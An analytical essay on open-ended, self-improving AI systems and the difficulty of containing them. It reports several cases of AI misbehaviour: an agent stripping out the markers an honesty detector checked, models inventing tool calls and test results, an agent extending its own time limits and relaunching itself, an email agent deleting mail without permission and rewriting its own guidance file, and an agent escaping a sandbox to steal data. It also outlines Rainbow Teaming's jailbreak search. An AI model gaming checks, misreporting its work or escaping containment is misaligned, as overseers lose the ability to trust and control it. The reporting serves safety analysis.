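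A more practical objection is that today's open-ended systems are too weak to do much damage, so safety work can wait. Sheth and colleagues want developers to build safety in from the beginning, even if that slows development. The case for waiting is fairly good for a program that evolves obstacle courses in a simulator, but poor for one that can run code on other people's computers. Weak systems are also the cheapest and safest for learning how to steer a search. In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues recommended using them for this, before a loss of control could do serious harm.

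## What current open-ended systems leave to the machine and what they fix

Most open-ended systems of 2025 and 2026 use a language model where earlier ones used random mutation. A language model can read a program, guess what is wrong with it and write a new version, so its changes work far more often than random bit flips did in Tierra. Many of these systems can also run commands on a computer, so containing them matters more than it did for a robot in a simulated maze.

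### A coding agent that rewrites itself

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would help. In practice, hardly any useful change can be proved to help. A new testing tool, for example, might improve a coding program, or it might cause the language model that uses it to make more mistakes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a trial, in which the system changes its own code and is then run on a coding test to find out whether the change helped.

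It starts with a single agent, made up of a language model and a Python program. The program provides the model's instructions and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The model never changes, so all improvement happens in the program.

Each cycle begins by choosing a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scorers have a better chance, and so do agents with few offspring. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, give the formula for a closely related system:

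```
weight = s / (1 + n)
s      = 1 / (1 + exp(-10 × (score - m)))
```

Here n is the number of working offspring the agent has, and m is the average of the three best scores in the archive. Suppose m is 0.4. An agent that scores 0.5 and has nine offspring gets a weight of about 0.07, while one that scores 0.3 and has none gets about 0.27, so the weaker agent is nearly four times as likely to become a parent.

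The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the test, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its program. The new agent then tries ten tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in Python projects. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a total of 200. The system discards agents that can no longer edit code, since they could not produce offspring, and adds all the others to the archive, however badly they score.

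After 80 cycles, which took about two weeks, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. A separate run on Polyglot, a test covering several programming languages, raised the share from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other practical improvements, the best SWE-bench agent could replace one passage in a file without rewriting the rest, and could make several attempts at a task and have a language model pick the best. These features also helped with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not been used in the run. With that model, the original agent solved 19 per cent of 200 tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent.

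Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without the archive, in which each agent built on the latest one. This version performed worse because one bad change made later progress harder.

The archive comes from novelty search and quality-diversity methods, but the Darwin Gödel Machine does not measure novelty. *Hyperagents* calls the division by 1 + n a novelty bonus, but n only counts an agent's offspring. An agent with no offspring gets the full bonus even if it is almost identical to another. The search is directed because the benchmark determines what counts as better, and its designers left open only how agents reach higher scores.

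### How it defeated a check on its honesty

When its input became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model in these experiments, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without making the call. In one log it reported that six software tests had passed, though it had never run them. Sakana AI, which helped build the system, adds in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the false log then misled the agent, which later treated its changes as having passed.

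Zhang and colleagues tried to get the system to fix this fault. They had the agent's program add special markers to its log whenever the model actually used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool call. On each of three tasks, an agent could score up to 1 for avoiding imitation, and up to 2 if the model also used tools in every call.

In a run of 150 cycles, agent 96 reached an average of 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had tried remedies such as deleting false claims of tool use. Agent 114 reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications. Against explicit instructions, the second modification had removed the markers the detector looked for, so the model could keep inventing tool calls and still score 2.

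GenProg's candidate had deleted its answer files through a random change. Here a language model had read the code and rewritten the lines that the check depended on, so it could conceivably have intended to cheat, but the evidence does not establish that it did. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector from the agent, and a comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a structured format, a common kind of tidying. They also found that this kind of cheating was more common when the agent could see the detector, which suggests that some agents were exploiting a check they could read.

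The sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, did not help here because the equipment that measured the agent was inside it, and the agent could edit part of that equipment. The researchers caught the change because the archive keeps every agent's code, so a person can compare each version with its parent. This works when someone has time to read 150 changes, but it would work less well with a million.

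### Moving the boundary outwards

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not rewrite some of what guided its improvement. Its designers wrote the prompt used to request a new feature from each parent, and they fixed the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, mainly to save computing time.

*Hyperagents* makes the prompt editable. A hyperagent combines a part that does the task with a part that modifies agents, and the modifying part can also rewrite itself. Zhang and colleagues tested it on predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The median test score rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for a reviewer program that people designed. The first agent scored 0 only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so the gain is less dramatic than it looks.

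The better evidence is that the system got better at improving. Zhang and colleagues took modifying parts that had evolved on paper review and a robotics task, froze them, and had them build graders for olympiad mathematics. Within 50 cycles the graders reached a median of 0.63, while the original modifying part typically made no progress. The evolved parts had added, unprompted, a record of past scores and a memory for lessons learned. One note records that a version had started accepting 94 per cent of papers, and sets out stricter criteria for the next.

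Zhang and colleagues still fixed the evaluator, the tasks, the language model, the number of cycles and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents. Their stated reasons were safety, preventing the system from gaming its evaluation, and keeping runs comparable. In a separate trial, they let the system rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. It soon arrived at versions of a standard method that balances high-scoring candidates against rarely chosen ones. The handwritten rule had the highest combined test score at 0.532, compared with 0.491 for the system's own rules and 0.428 for random choice, though the differences were not statistically significant.

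*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other successors that change different parts of the design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by what its descendants achieve. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while it works on a task, which leaves no pause for a test or a person to check the change before the agent uses it.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) counts Hyperagents among "fully open-ended systems", a stronger claim than the designers of Hyperagents make. They report that improvement levels off within a few hundred cycles, possibly because the tasks and the scoring never change.

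### A model of what people find interesting

A system without a benchmark needs another way to decide what is worth keeping. In OMNI (2023), Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune gave part of that decision to a language model while training agents in simulated worlds with many possible tasks. It is sensible to have an agent practise tasks on which it is making progress, but that rule alone can trap it in trivial variations. After learning to collect one piece of wood, it can make progress on collecting two, then three, then four.

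OMNI gives a language model a list of the tasks the agent can already do and uses it to pick out interesting ones from the rest. The agent then mostly practises tasks that it has not yet mastered and that the model has labelled interesting. Because the model was trained on a large amount of human writing, it can label collecting a fourth piece of wood as dull and making a tool as interesting without anyone having to write a formula for interestingness.

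This gives up some of what Lehman and Stanley had valued in novelty search, which kept a behaviour whether or not anyone saw the point of it. A model of human interest will tend to reject a stepping stone that looks dull to people. It would probably be like popularity on Picbreeder, a useful guide that still missed many ancestors of good results. A system could also learn to exploit the model, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine got around its detector.

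Cao and Yang separate two problems that such a judge faces. The first is delay, as with a drug that may take years to test even though people know what success would look like. The second is that people may not yet have the standard by which they would later value a new concept. Cao and Yang suggest maintaining populations of explorers that keep apparently useless ideas until a use turns up. This is close to an archive that admits ideas without judging them, and it would bring back the problem OMNI was meant to solve, because most of those ideas would never prove useful.

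Artificial-life researchers have done something similar. In December 2024, Akarsh Kumar, Stanley and colleagues introduced ASAL, which searches for interesting simulations, including flocks and cellular automata. It uses a model trained on images and their captions to turn each picture into a list of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar numbers. A researcher can describe a target in words, ask for a simulation whose pictures keep changing by the model's measure, or ask for a collection of simulations that differ as much as possible. The last two searches have no target, but the model's numbers determine what counts as a difference, so the search might miss something that looked like nothing in the training pictures. Ray had worried that he would recognise only the digital creatures that resembled real ones, and ASAL builds that limitation into the search.

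In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, the user supplies a program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result, so the system doesn't have to judge what is interesting. Language models then propose changes, and a database keeps a varied set of high-scoring programs. This is directed search, as in Holland's genetic algorithms, but with a much better source of mutations.

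The AI Scientist, from Sakana AI, goes further towards choosing its own questions. Given a broad area, it proposes ideas, searches the literature to check that they are new, runs experiments and writes a paper. During tests of the first version in 2024, it wrote code that kept relaunching itself until a person stepped in. When an experiment ran out of time, the system tried to extend the time limit instead of making its code faster. It could try this because it could edit the experiment, whereas Sims's cheating creatures had no way to change how long their tests lasted. The developers listed these episodes as "bloopers", the word Sims had used for his creatures, but they also admitted that the system had very little sandboxing and recommended more.

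### Looking for failures on purpose

Surprise is useful when the aim is to find out how a system fails. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes Rainbow Teaming, which uses evolutionary search to find prompts that make a language model produce harmful answers. Like MAP-Elites, it stores what it finds in a grid. One side might list kinds of harm, such as fraud or violence, and the other might list styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling. The program takes a prompt from the grid and has a language model rewrite it to fit another cell. Another model then compares the target's answers to the new prompt and the prompt already in that cell, and the prompt that produced the more harmful answer is kept.

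The grid forces variety, whereas a search that kept only the most effective attack might find many versions of one trick. A weak attack in one cell can also lead to a strong one in another. Developers can then train the target to refuse the prompts in the archive. Meta used the method to test and improve its Llama 3 models.

The tester wants attacks they can't predict, because predictable ones would add little to a handwritten list. But people choose the grid's two axes, and an attack that fits none of the listed styles may never appear. If the target withstands the attacks across the whole grid, that is good evidence that it resists those kinds of attack, but weak evidence that it resists others. The search is equally useful to an attacker with access to the target.

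### What its advocates now say about control

In 2019, Clune called AI-generating algorithms an attempt at a runaway process. He is now trying to build self-improving AI commercially at Recursive Superintelligence, which he co-founded with former Google DeepMind scientist Tim Rocktäschel and others. Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) describes the company's bet that AI systems will improve themselves by analysing their own performance, without human intervention. In its launch statement, the company promises to do this through "open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation".

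In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune says he has lost sleep over the question. He lists the ability to surprise people as one of the particular risks of open-ended algorithms. He goes ahead because he expects the benefits to outweigh the risks, believes somebody will build self-improving AI anyway, and thinks open-ended search can make AI safer, citing Rainbow Teaming as one example. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, reports that Clune told Der Spiegel he saw about a 10 per cent chance of self-improving AI within two years and 50 per cent within five.

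The argument from inevitability is a good reason for someone worried about safety to study such systems. It is a weaker reason to found a company that aims to build them quickly, because the arrival date of even an inevitable technology can change, and people working on safeguards could use those five years. Clune could reply that it is better for a careful company to lead the field than a careless one. That depends on how the company behaves under competition, and Schlak found its founders guarded about how they were proceeding.

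Rocktäschel emphasises the limits of human understanding, borrowing the writer Stanisław Lem's idea of an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to keep up, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. AI might help people past that barrier by condensing existing knowledge, but it might also add discoveries faster than anyone can absorb them. A system that people could no longer learn from would not meet the definition of open-endedness that Rocktäschel helped to write.

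Recursive's first published results are more conventional than its launch statement. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and chooses the next one. People chose the "target objective" it pursues. The system set records on three benchmarks, for training language models and for speeding up code on graphics chips. In a July announcement published by Amazon, which is supplying computing power, Recursive said that its advantage would compound as its research loops ran autonomously.

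Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, made the same point to Schlak in June 2026. He said that humans still decided which part of the code an AI should improve, and that the main obstacle to autonomy was verification. A system can't build on its changes if it can't tell whether they were good. Schmidhuber expects robots to remove the remaining barriers by building more robots, leading to a "civilization of machines" that replicate and improve themselves. He presents this as a forecast, and few current researchers describe anything so close to de Garis's artilects.

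### Outside the laboratory

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people connect to their own accounts and leave to work. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which it began to delete its user's email, although the user had told it to ask before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software condensed the conversation and dropped that instruction. The agent carried on with its task, and the user could not stop it remotely.

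In another reported case, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to SOUL.md, a file that guides its behaviour. Its owner noticed the changed behaviour two weeks later. Some add-ons now let agents rewrite their own settings, prompts and memory without asking. Sheth and colleagues also cite research which found that the behaviour of agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, drifted over time and responded to incentives.

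The agent deleted the email because it lost an instruction, which is an ordinary software failure. The failure mattered because the agent had access to a real inbox and its user had no working off switch. Sheth and colleagues present the case as an example of the unpredictability that comes with open-endedness, but the agent was not looking for anything new, and deleting email is hardly novel. The SOUL.md case fits their argument better, because the agent changed what would guide it later. The Darwin Gödel Machine did much the same when it removed the markers, but its researchers kept each version and compared them.

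Ray contained his organisms in a closed internet reserve. The makers of an email assistant cannot contain it the same way, because it has to act on real accounts to be useful.

Containment has also failed at OpenAI, which disclosed in July 2026 that an agent running on two of its models had escaped a protected test environment through a previously unknown weakness. According to Schlak, the agent reached the internet, broke into another AI company's system and stole data, and this went undiscovered for several days. Schlak also relays a Reuters report that an OpenAI model had left notes on how its future versions could get around internal security measures. It is unclear whether this was one of the two models behind the escape. By the end of July OpenAI was advertising for a specialist in preventing risks from self-improving systems.

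Nothing in these reports suggests that the agents were running an open-ended search. An open-ended system built from similar models would presumably be just as able to get around boundaries, and would also have a reason to try things nobody had tried before.

### How much of the older attitude survives

The systems differ most in what they may change and where they run:

| System | Who sets the goal | Who judges novelty | What it may rewrite | Where it runs | How unexpected acts come to light |
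|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Researchers, through a benchmark | Nobody | Its own program, but not its language model | Sandbox with limited web access | People compare versions of the code |
| Hyperagents | Researchers, through benchmarks | Nobody | Its program, including the part that improves it | Sandbox without general internet access | Researchers log and publish every change |
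| AlphaEvolve | The user, through a scoring function | A database that keeps varied programs | Marked parts of the user's program | Google's computers | Engineers can read and test the code |
| AI Scientist | People choose the area, and it chooses the question | A language model that searches the literature | Experiments and papers | Little sandboxing in the first version | Developers described them in their paper |
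| ASAL | Researchers, or nobody in two of its three searches | A model trained on images and captions | The settings of a simulation | Inside the simulation | Researchers look at the results |
| OpenClaw | The user | Nobody | Its settings, prompts and memory, with some add-ons | The user's own accounts | The user notices |

Researchers still want unpredictable results almost as much as they once did. AlphaEvolve would be pointless if its users could foresee the code it returned, as would Rainbow Teaming if testers could foresee the attacks. But while some artificial-life researchers once accepted surprise as a success by itself, few of the researchers behind these newer systems would. The result also has to pass a test or score well on a model of human interest. The reasons for wanting surprise have changed too. Ray wanted to know whether evolution could invent things by itself, whereas most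 of the newer systems are meant to produce something useful.

ASAL still allows undirected search, in a closed simulation where it can do no harm, but the systems that have attracted the most money and computing power optimize a score. Zhang and colleagues would like to change this by having the tasks evolve along with the agents, so that no single objective limits the search. For now, the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on a benchmark, which is easier to fool than the experimenter's judgment that Turing relied on for his child machine.

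None of the builders quoted here wants a system that operators cannot stop. But containment has become harder to maintain because it now makes systems less useful. Ray's simulated computer protected his neighbours and also helped his organisms survive mutation. A sandbox around a modern agent protects other people by keeping the agent away from much of the work its users want done, which creates commercial pressure to loosen it even if everyone involved would prefer to be safe.

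The papers also disagree about where the boundary should finally lie. In 2025 the Darwin Gödel Machine paper suggested exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. The 2026 Hyperagents paper, which Jenny Zhang and Clune also co-wrote, points out that every system has some fixed boundary. It proposes to keep moving that boundary outwards, so that the system can change its evaluation, its execution environment and "eventually its hardware", provided the safety problems are worked out first. But a system that could rewrite its execution environment could rewrite its sandbox, and one that could alter its hardware might gain control of its off switch. The two proposals are compatible only if the part that can halt the system stays outside everything the system is allowed to change.
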